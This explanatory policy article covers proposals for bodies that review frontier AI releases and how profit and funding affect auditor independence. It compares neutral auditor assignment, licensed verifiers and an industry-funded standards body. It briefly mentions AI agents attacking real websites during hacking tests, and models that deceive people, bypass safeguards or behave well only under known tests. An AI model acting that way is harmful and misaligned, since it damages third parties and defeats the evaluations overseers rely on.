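# Clearinghouses for dangerous AI releases and the effect of profit incentives on their independence

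## What a release clearinghouse is and how the idea arose

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, mostly decide for themselves when to release one. They test a model in-house first, and some also hire outside specialists to test it. Since 2022, academics, legislators and a few of the companies' own executives have proposed a shared body that would stand between developers and the public, so that the firm that gains from a launch no longer makes the decision alone. *Release clearinghouse* is a working term for any such body. Most of the proposals use another name, such as review board, registry, standards body or verification organisation, and they differ a great deal in what the body would do.

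### Four jobs

A release clearinghouse might do any of the following:

- Set the tests, which means deciding what dangers reviewers must look for and what result is good enough.
- Run the tests with its own staff, or commission others to run them.
- Choose the reviewers, by deciding which outside firm examines which developer's model.
- Permit or delay the release once the results are in.

Different organisations can easily do these jobs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first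 AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A benchmark cannot settle whether such a finding should delay a launch, so someone has to make that decision, which is the fourth job.

The first job is already difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American bills and plans, warns that assessors still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts agree on little about the main risks.

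The proposals differ in who does these jobs and who pays for them. In 2026, evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes keeping a market but licensing the firms in it. Government would set safety standards, licensed verifiers would compete to check systems against them, and developers could opt in to earn a mark of trust and a clearer legal position. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign the auditors. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Nguyen, Tabassi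 and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). FINRA polices American brokers, who fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for voluntary review by federal agencies.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can stop a release |
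|---|---|---|---|
| No shared body | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Licensed verifiers (Fathom) | The developer, as a customer | The developer, from a licensed pool | The developer, which forgoes the mark of trust if it skips verification |
| Neutral intermediary (Federation of American Scientists) | Developers that opt in to a fee | The clearinghouse | The developer; the memo's four recommendations include no veto |
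| Standards body on FINRA's pattern (Hassabis, in Nguyen and colleagues) | Member firms | The body, which uses its own examiners | The body, if it gets powers like FINRA's to suspend a member |
| Federal review (Federal Register) | The taxpayer | Federal agencies | The developer; the order authorises no mandatory licence |

The entries for the standards body describe how FINRA treats brokers, and an AI version could work differently. Even so, the last column shows surprisingly few bodies that can block a release. In most of these designs, the shared body gives a judgement and the developer can still launch against it, with some damage to its reputation.

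### Why release is the point of control

A developer can release a model by publishing its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an interface, usually called an API. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that this lets the developer monitor use and revoke access. It also described intermediate options, in which the developer runs an experiment on an outside researcher's behalf or lets researchers work with the weights in an environment it hosts and controls. Stanford CRFM's essay *In response to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (2021) had already objected that the debate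 treated release as a yes-or-no choice.

A hosted service can also open in stages. Liang and colleagues described a release that starts with colleagues the developer trusts, then extends to applicants it approves, and finally to everyone. Each expansion would depend on conditions such as a waiting period or a safety standard. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, because it was worried by the model's skill at finding flaws in software. On 2 June it extended access to roughly 150 more organisations but kept the general public out, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). If a reviewer misses something in a model released this way, the developer can still narrow or withdraw access, though it cannot undo harm already done. A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so a review before release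 is far more valuable for such models, and a careless one far more harmful.

The texts define a release differently, which affects when a review would begin. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available in commerce to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It exempts access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving a model to a reviewer would not count as deploying it. The executive order sets its review period by counting back from the date a developer plans to give a model to other trusted partners, which may come well before any public launch. A written description can also amount to a release, because a sufficiently detailed paper could let a well-funded group rebuild the model, as Liang and colleagues observed.

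However, a check at release does not prevent harm that happens during testing. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites while evaluators were testing the agents' ability to hack.

### The other clearinghouse

The US government's "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" has a similar name but deals with software flaws, not AI releases. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump directed the Treasury Secretary to form it within 30 days, in consultation with the government's cybersecurity officials. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities so that searchers do not interfere with each other's work, confirms the ones they find, and decides which to fix first and how patches reach users. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

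The order's clearinghouse deals with patching software, not reviewing models for release. The order's next section covers those reviews through a separate voluntary framework that lets agencies examine a model for up to 30 days. A summer 2026 headline about Washington's "AI clearinghouse" is therefore probably about patching software, while the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed that September is about auditing models.

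### From research access to release

The Foundation Models Review Board, which Liang and colleagues proposed at Stanford in May 2022, was much narrower than a release authority, though in hindsight it often looks like the first version of one. The board would have reviewed researchers' requests for access to models, but the release of products to customers was outside the proposal's scope.

Under this procedure, a developer would announce which models it was willing to share and which questions about them it considered most urgent. An outside researcher would submit a two- or three-page application stating the aim of the work, the kind of access and computing budget it needed, and how they would handle ethical and security risks. The board's chairs would send the application to at least three members, including the developer. These reviewers would assess its scientific merit, the importance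 of the topic and the soundness of the ethics statement, and the chairs would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would then decide. It could go against the recommendation, but the wider community would be able to see that it had.

So the board was to do little of the fourth job and none of the others. The proposal's account of the problem has held up better than the board's design. Liang and colleagues objected to each developer setting its release policy alone, partly because one careless release could hurt everybody and partly because strong economic incentives to move quickly lead companies to underinvest in responsible practice. They also saw that choosing members would be awkward, because the public would rightly distrust a board that developers dominated, while a board without developers might lose touch with how models are built. They did not say who would pay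 for the board.

In 2023 the proposals shifted from giving advice on research access to requiring permission for products. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also called for independent audits. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, argued for safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and enforcement that might include licences. It listed outside scrutiny of a model's behaviour among the steps to take before deployment. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body that would issue licences and audit the companies seeking them, but Congress enacted none of these proposals.

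The following year, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) made a much more modest proposal. Each national government would keep a database of frontier models, and developers would have to register a model before deploying it. They would report, among other things, the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, their security measures, and the results of any evaluations they had run themselves. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The plan expressly left out licences and mandatory standards, and the registry would do none of the four jobs. Officials would learn what a developer had found but would not check it. However, developers would be fined a percentage of annual turnover for failing to register, and other businesses would be allowed to use only registered models. A developer that failed to register would have trouble finding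 lawful customers, so the government would have some power over release even if no official ever judged the model.

The question became practical in 2026. According to Center for American Progress (2026), Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, and the danger the model posed to cybersecurity, set off the process that led to the June order and then to a review framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August and declined to publish. In June the administration also effectively restricted the deployment of Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Officials were therefore delaying releases before anyone had settled who should review a model and by what rules.

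### Two ways profit could spoil a review

People who worry about profit in this setting are usually worried about one of two things, and it helps to keep them apart.

One is the money paid to the reviewer. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody asks it to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditing bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that such contracts can pose a conflict of interest. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Demand for evaluators is growing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is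 safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document at the White House in late September that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The same article describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

Reviewers depend on developers for access to models as well as for money. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that organisations without a relationship with the AI companies often cannot get full access to models and training data. Even an evaluator that took no fee could therefore have reason to stay on good terms with a developer.

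The other worry is that each week of review costs a developer money, because companies plan launches months ahead and time them around customers and competitors. The history of the June order suggests how hard developers will bargain over this time, even when they may decline the review. A draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives argued this would slow product releases. The signed version allows 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had wanted 14.

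Solving one of these problems can leave the other in place. If an administrator pays every reviewer out of a common fund, reviewers don't have to fear losing clients, but developers still lose just as much by waiting and will press just as hard for a short review. The same is true when the reviewers are government employees on public salaries. Where developers choose their own reviewers, the two pressures also reinforce each other, because a company in a hurry has good reason to pick a fast reviewer.

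Profit can also give developers a reason to seek review. Lisa Falzone, who runs a security company, told TechTarget that businesses choosing a supplier could come to treat a federal review as a sign of trustworthiness, and Fathom relies on much the same motive to attract developers. How much this motive supports strict review depends on whether customers can tell a strict review from a lenient one. If they can't, a lenient review earns the same trust and takes less time.

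### Where the positions part

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts some outside testing, but they disagree first about whether a developer should be allowed to choose and pay its own reviewer. Fathom trusts licensing and competition to keep verifiers honest, while the Federation of American Scientists thinks a neutral party has to assign the reviewer. The disagreement rests on whether reviewers favour the clients who pay them, which has been tested in other industries.

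People who agree that the way reviewers are paid must change still disagree about what should replace it. If developers pay fees into a shared pool, no reviewer is paid by a single developer, but the clearinghouse as a whole still depends on the industry's money. It must also recruit from a small field in which many of the qualified people have worked for the developers or may hope to. Public funding avoids the fees but brings the government's own interests into the review.

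If a clearinghouse can only publish its opinion, it depends on developers to follow that opinion even when doing so is expensive. The power to stop a launch would let it do more good but also more damage, because a rival, politician or large incumbent that captured the clearinghouse would gain control over who may compete.

Sceptics of any central body also argue that concentrating judgement there makes errors harder to see. In August, Cato Institute (2026) raised this objection to the unpublished federal framework, arguing that outsiders would not know the criteria, the participating companies or the reasoning behind a result, and so could not check whether the review had found anything.

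## The case for a neutral intermediary that assigns the auditors

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would choose which auditor examines which developer's model. Their memo for the Federation of American Scientists points out that toymakers and drug companies cannot simply certify their own products as safe, while AI developers either run their own evaluations or select the vendor that runs them. Garcia and Siegel Singh worry more about conflicts of interest between developers and the firms they hire than about a central body hiding its mistakes from outsiders, which is what critics of such a body fear.

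### The four recommendations

The memo makes four recommendations:

- Create the clearinghouse, through which the government would oversee private audit firms.
- Accredit auditors, who would have to meet minimum benchmarks and standards before taking part.
- Use a fee from developers that opt in to finance the accredited auditors, including firms new to the field.
- Have the clearinghouse assign each audit, so that the developer no longer picks the firm.

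When developers choose their own auditors, an auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the client. If the clearinghouse assigns the auditors instead, a developer can't drop a strict firm or reward a lenient one. Economists have tested this arrangement on pollution auditors in India. Assignment also helps when every auditor is honest, because some are more thorough than others and a developer that can choose among them will tend to end up with a less thorough one.

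Garcia and Siegel Singh compare their scheme with the auditing of company accounts, where an independent board accredits the auditors under government oversight. In the United States that board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can punish them, but each company still hires its own auditor. The clearinghouse would go further and assign the auditors.

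Assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, warned in its 2024 *Ecosystem Requirements* that the supply of capable evaluators was lagging behind AI itself. Many existing organisations are small, which makes them vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. If only two accredited firms can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one of them has just worked for the developer, the clearinghouse has no choice of auditor. Neutral assignment therefore depends on the money for new auditors, which is also a benefit in its own right.

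### One model's path through the clearinghouse

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans to launch it in two months. As summarized, the four recommendations specify some of what would happen next and leave the rest to Congress or the clearinghouse.

1. The developer requests an audit and pays the fee. Because the fee is opt-in, the developer starts the process, and the recommendations set no deadline for doing so. It might come forward before trusted customers get the model, or a week before the public launch, when there is little time to fix anything. It is also open whether a developer opts in for all its models or for one at a time. In the second case, it could submit only the models it expects to do well.

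2. The clearinghouse assigns an accredited auditor. It could draw lots, which is hard to manipulate but might send a cybersecurity firm to do a biologist's job. It could match auditors to models by expertise, which gives its officials discretion and therefore gives developers someone to lobby. Developers would also want a right to object, for instance if the auditor advises a competitor. Without a limit on objections, a developer could keep refusing firms until it got the one it wanted.

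3. The auditor gets access to the model. Neutral assignment gives the auditor a job but no power to inspect the developer's servers. Someone has to decide whether the auditor may see only the model's answers or also its weights, its training records and the company's own test results, and what happens if the company refuses.

4. The auditor runs the tests. The benchmarks in the second recommendation apply to auditors, who must show that they are competent. A separate standard has to define what result is acceptable for a model, and somebody has to write it.

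5. The auditor delivers a finding. Garcia and Siegel Singh want the clearinghouse to strengthen trust in AI, which is only possible if the public learns something from the audit. Open points include how much of the report to publish and whether the developer may comment on a draft. Perhaps the most important is whether a developer can withdraw halfway through. If it can do so quietly, the published record will consist mostly of passes.

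6. The developer decides whether to launch. An opinion article in Accounting Today considers a review without a veto too weak. It argues that Congress should attach automatic consequences to any serious violation that an independent examiner confirms, because a company can otherwise log a finding and carry on.

A second memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out comparable steps for a different scheme, the voluntary federal review under Executive Order 14409. A developer would volunteer a model, and the Defense Department would assign it to a federally funded research centre, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment against classified benchmarks and preserve full logs. It would then send the agencies a classified report with one of three verdicts for each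 standard: the model exceeds the threshold, it does not, or the result is undetermined. The director of the National Security Agency would decide whether the model falls under the order's special procedures.

Outsiders would never read these reports, so the scheme could not build public trust the way the clearinghouse is meant to. Still, a clearinghouse would need a procedure about as specific as this one, and the "undetermined" verdict would be useful to any reviewer whose tests are inconclusive. The memo estimates that the work would cost $20 million to $50 million a year after a more expensive first year, with 15 to 30 evaluations annually at the start. That is about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. These figures are rough because the memo calls its staffing estimate hypothetical.

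### A developer that stays out

Under the four recommendations, a developer can decline to join the clearinghouse without breaking any rule. It then pays no fee, chooses its own evaluator or none, and launches when it likes. It gives up the clearinghouse's finding, but this only harms the developer if customers, insurers or officials care about it.

The fee is unlikely to keep a large developer away. If the clearinghouse cost as much as the research centres and six developers shared the bill, each would pay roughly $3 million to $8 million a year. If three of them left, the others' shares would double but would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The fee would be a much greater burden on a small developer. Delay and the possibility of a bad result are stronger reasons to stay out. These matter most to a developer that suspects its model would do badly, so the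 clearinghouse would tend to receive the models that least need checking.

Customers would be suspicious of a developer that stayed out if nearly every other developer took part. But a developer could plausibly blame the expense or the risk to its trade secrets if only two of six had joined. Whether staying out looks suspicious therefore depends largely on whether something outside the clearinghouse pushes developers to join early.

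Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expects some of this push to come from the market. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates outside audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he thinks insurers could demand an independent evaluation before they write a policy, and large companies could do the same before they build a model into important processes. This seems plausible for harms that fall on the buyer. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model makes costly errors, but much less reason to pay for evidence that a stranger can't use it to design a pathogen. That kind of danger is the main reason people want a review before release.

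### Why private auditors under a public overseer

The government could instead test the models itself. Garcia and Siegel Singh think two Supreme Court rulings have made this less attractive by weakening the expertise and independence of federal agencies just when they could have taken on the job.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the rule under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves. If Congress ordered an agency to keep "unreasonably dangerous" models off the market, the agency could define that phrase, but a judge who read the statute differently could overturn the definition.

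*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's power to dismiss the people who run an agency. In 2025, President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although its statute allows a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935. Garcia and Siegel Singh count the *Slaughter* decision among those that reduce agencies' independence. A commissioner whom the president can fire at any time has a reason to consider the president's wishes before ruling on a product from a company the president likes.

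*Slaughter* supports their argument better than *Loper Bright* does. *Loper Bright* deals with the meaning of statutes, and judges still owe agencies some deference on questions of fact. Whether a model can help a novice break into a power station's computers is mostly a question of fact. Congress can also write a precise statute or explicitly leave a definition to the agency.

The clearinghouse would be a federal body too, which weakens the argument from *Slaughter*. A president who controlled its leaders could influence which firms it accredited and which of them it assigned. Something similar happened to the PCAOB in 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down the rule that shielded its members from removal and left the Securities and Exchange Commission free to dismiss them.

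Private auditors would still add some protection. A president can't order a private firm to change its finding. People could also notice if the clearinghouse stopped giving work to a firm that had written a critical report, but only if the clearinghouse published its assignments, so publication is important to this design.

### How deep an audit goes

A neutral auditor can still miss a great deal if the developer shows it very little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, concentrated on this problem eight months before the clearinghouse memo. They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions, and models that it uses internally and never releases. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves:

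- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly concern one particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
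- Level 3 would require auditors to take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and to look at its systems and processes more completely.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. The Decoder reports that the proposal calls this "treaty-grade" assurance, meaning that countries could base an agreement on it.

Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels, and they call for research and pilot projects to make such audits possible.

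These levels and the clearinghouse address different weaknesses. An auditor that the clearinghouse picked by lot might, with Level 1 access, miss a problem that a firm the developer chose would find by interviewing staff and reading training records. The chosen firm might then play the problem down. A good review needs both access and independence, and the clearinghouse's recommendations mostly concern independence.

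To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers, and standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for a favourable firm. They also want an accreditation programme and a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. These proposals are much like Garcia and Siegel Singh's, except that Brundage and colleagues don't propose assigning auditors and only urge people to explore other ways of paying them. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well, but their organisations could also gain from more demand for it.

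Developers keep adjusting models and the software around them after release, so an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A clearinghouse that reviews models at release would then have to decide which changes require a new audit and whether to send the same auditor, who would already know the system but might defend the earlier verdict.

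### What the law provides

Lawmakers have done more to license and register auditors than to decide who assigns them. Going by supporters' and reporters' descriptions, none of the measures below has a neutral body assign the auditors.

- **California, SB 813.** This is the law on verification standards that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Standards for reviewers don't in themselves oblige a developer to hire one, or take the choice of reviewer away from the developer.

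- **California, AB 1405.** This is the registry law. California Legislature's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a version of the bill from before the signing, covers people and firms that assess an AI system on someone else's behalf, when they do so under a state statute. The duty to undergo an audit therefore has to come from some other law. In an earlier draft, the California Legislature (2025) asked each auditor to file a written procedure that was detailed enough for a third party to check its audits against. A registry of this kind tells a developer whom it may hire and leaves the hiring to the developer.

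- **Illinois, SB 315.** This law requires a third-party audit every year, according to Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit*. Airia sells AI governance software and benefits when companies expect strict rules, so its summary is weak evidence of what the statute requires. If it is right, Illinois compels review while the California laws mostly regulate reviewers. A yearly duty would still let developers shop for an easy auditor unless someone else made the choice.

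- **Connecticut's pilot.** In May 2026, the state authorised a voluntary pilot of the verification model that Fathom promotes, by Fathom's own account. Accounts differ on the bill's number, and Garcia and Siegel Singh cite Connecticut's law as Senate Bill 5. Virginia had ordered a study of the same model in April.

- **The Great American AI Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published this as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, so it binds nobody. Verifiers with a licence from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would watch frontier models for catastrophic risk. If a verifier found a violation or an imminent threat, it would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene or impose penalties. Airia mentions audits twice a year, which suggests that review would be compulsory. CAISI would decide who may do the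 work, which is different from deciding who examines a particular company.

- **The FRONTIER AI Act.** The exemption in Trahan's bill for access by evaluators neither requires a review nor determines who the reviewer is.

The companies' own proposals differ on who should choose the auditor. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers seeking out lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let developers retain their own auditor, according to Fathom. Anthropic would also let the government block or deter a release that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, whereas OpenAI would give the government an advisory role. Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers and ranks these plans by how closely they match its own, but its description of who would choose the auditor is specific enough to be useful.

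Fathom thinks catastrophic risks are too serious for review to be optional. It also concedes that a competitive market of verifiers fits voluntary review better than compulsory review, which helps the case for assignment. A developer that volunteers for verification wants to persuade customers, so it has some interest in choosing a verifier they respect, whereas a developer under a legal duty needs only the certificate and can get it from the most lenient verifier. Assignment is therefore most valuable where review is compulsory. But Garcia and Siegel Singh pair it with an opt-in fee, so their strongest protection would apply only to developers that had agreed to it.

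### Accreditation before the tests are ready

The main objection to all of these schemes is that accreditation proves little when nobody has validated the tests. An accrediting body can check that a firm follows its procedures, protects secrets and has no stake in the result, but these checks don't show that a model which passes the firm's tests is safe.

The objection that audits are being required before there are standards for them is older than the current proposals. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* reported in 2024 that commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before criteria were agreed. The agency itself saw a problem in lawmakers proposing compulsory audits without clear guidance on how to do them. In California, Newsom has since signed the auditing laws, but his expert group has yet to advise whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit, Jefferson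 Public Radio reported in October. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for their own work.

Better standards would not solve the whole problem, because the tests are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative about anything beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. Results get less reliable as testing moves from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several interacting AI agents.

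The result of an AI evaluation depends heavily on the tools, memory and computing budget that the evaluator gives the model, a point that OpenAI made in its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, according to Fathom. This limits the comparison that supporters of outside review draw with car crash tests, which are useful because a car hits a wall in the laboratory in much the same way as on the road. Two competent and honest auditors who set up the same AI model differently could reach different verdicts. If a clearinghouse assigned auditors at random before they had agreed on a method, a developer's result would depend partly on which auditor it was assigned.

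An empty certificate could also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For instance, a company might show its certificate to a court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

The usual reply is that lawmakers can phase in duties as the methods improve. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the dilemma behind this approach. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with this by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and empowering government bodies to check the companies'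 claims. Later laws can then draw on what officials learn.

A clearinghouse could start in the same way, with questions that auditors can already answer. An auditor doesn't need to predict a model's behaviour to find out whether the company ran the tests it reported, left out the bad results, or protects its weights as well as it claims. Much of Level 2 consists of checks like these. Fathom thinks these checks are not enough and insists that verifiers must examine the models themselves, because a company's reports can be accurate even when its model is dangerous.

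Fathom is right about the decision to release, which depends on what the model will do once people have it. Phasing in duties gets honest information about the company's conduct sooner, but it can't produce a forecast that the science does not yet support. In the meantime, a clearinghouse could reduce the risk of false comfort by printing the assurance level on every finding and reporting "undetermined" when that is accurate. The law would also need a date or a trigger for the stricter duties, because developers that have earned a mark of trust under easy tests will have little reason to ask for harder ones. Auditors whose methods the harder tests would replace will also have little reason to ask for them.

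## The case for a standards body funded by the industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a single standards body that could afford to hire people able to write tests for dangerous capabilities and keep them up to date. Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, so the body would oversee his own company. He modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' regulator that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Ten weeks later, the companies working on the idea were planning a version with no government supervisor.

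### Hassabis's plan

The standards body would first choose benchmarks to determine which models it covers. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The rule could apply to foreign models as well as American ones, and to downloadable models as well as hosted ones. Models below the thresholds, for instance those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

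Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than its size or training cost does. But the body would update its benchmarks to keep pace with AI, and if the thresholds rise as the best models improve, a model that needed a review in 2026 might fall below the threshold in 2028. A small company could then release an equivalent model without review, and it might be just as useful to an attacker as the original. The body could keep a fixed threshold for dangers like biological weapons, though Hassabis doesn't discuss this.

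At first, developers would share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in the June executive order. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Examiners would measure a model's skill at cyberattacks and knowledge of dangerous biology, and could check whether it tries to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. They would also check whether it writes out its reasoning in words people can read. After release, developers would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

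Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the tests can train a model on them, even by accident, and the model may then behave well in testing and badly elsewhere. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter at first and retiring those that have become too easy. But under his plan, the companies would have the most influence over the tests in the first years, when the body is deciding what counts as a pass.

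Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the US market. The body could then block a release, unlike most of its rivals. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the procedure was ready. Congress would presumably have to pass a law, since a private organisation can't bar models from the market by itself.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. This would go further than reviewing releases, and an agreement between rivals to slow development raises antitrust questions.

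Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Some press reports say the independents would be a majority, but Hassabis writes only that the board "includes" them, so company executives could still outnumber them.

### What the industry's money would buy

Hassabis wants the industry to fund the body because it needs excellent staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. A government agency has to follow public pay scales, which fall far below what AI companies offer, while a private organisation can set its own salaries. The companies also employ most of the people who know how to get a model to show its full abilities. If the examiners are less skilled than the developers, they may record that a model can't do something when they have failed to make it do so.

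Speed is another advantage. A federal agency that wants to change a binding rule usually has to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them, which can take years. A private body could replace a test within weeks. Supervision would remove some of this advantage, because the supervisor would want to approve changes too. However, it could approve the broad rules and let the examiners change the questions.

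I find the argument about competition stronger than either of these, and it doesn't depend on who pays.

Hassabis describes the developers as locked in "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". Suppose three of them are about to launch similar models. If only one spends another month on testing, it may lose customers to the other two, but if all three do, none loses ground to the others. Each might therefore welcome a rule that requires everyone to test for longer, even if it would refuse to do so alone.

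Companies' own safety policies fit this account. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment by a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that the leading developers had published fuller policies but that these had "weak teeth". The policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A company that sets a numerical threshold on its own risks a rival choosing a looser one, and a common standard would remove that risk.

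This only works if every serious competitor takes part. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that stays out gets the head start that the others have given up. The argument about competition therefore supports the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan much better than the voluntary one.

### How FINRA works

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. A firm that leaves FINRA has to give up that business. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading.

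FINRA writes rules for its member firms but must file them with the SEC, which normally invites public comment and can reject them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms, and its enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA, and FINRA's by-laws give members of the public more board seats than the industry.

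Hassabis's plan keeps the industry funding and the federal oversight, though he doesn't name the agency. Membership wouldn't be compulsory at first, and he doesn't describe a procedure for approving rules, a scale of penalties or a route of appeal. These omissions matter. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm on a fast track before the SEC could review the decision. Judges would probably ask who reviews an AI standards body that could shut a developer out of the American market.

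### FINRA's record

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of the advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

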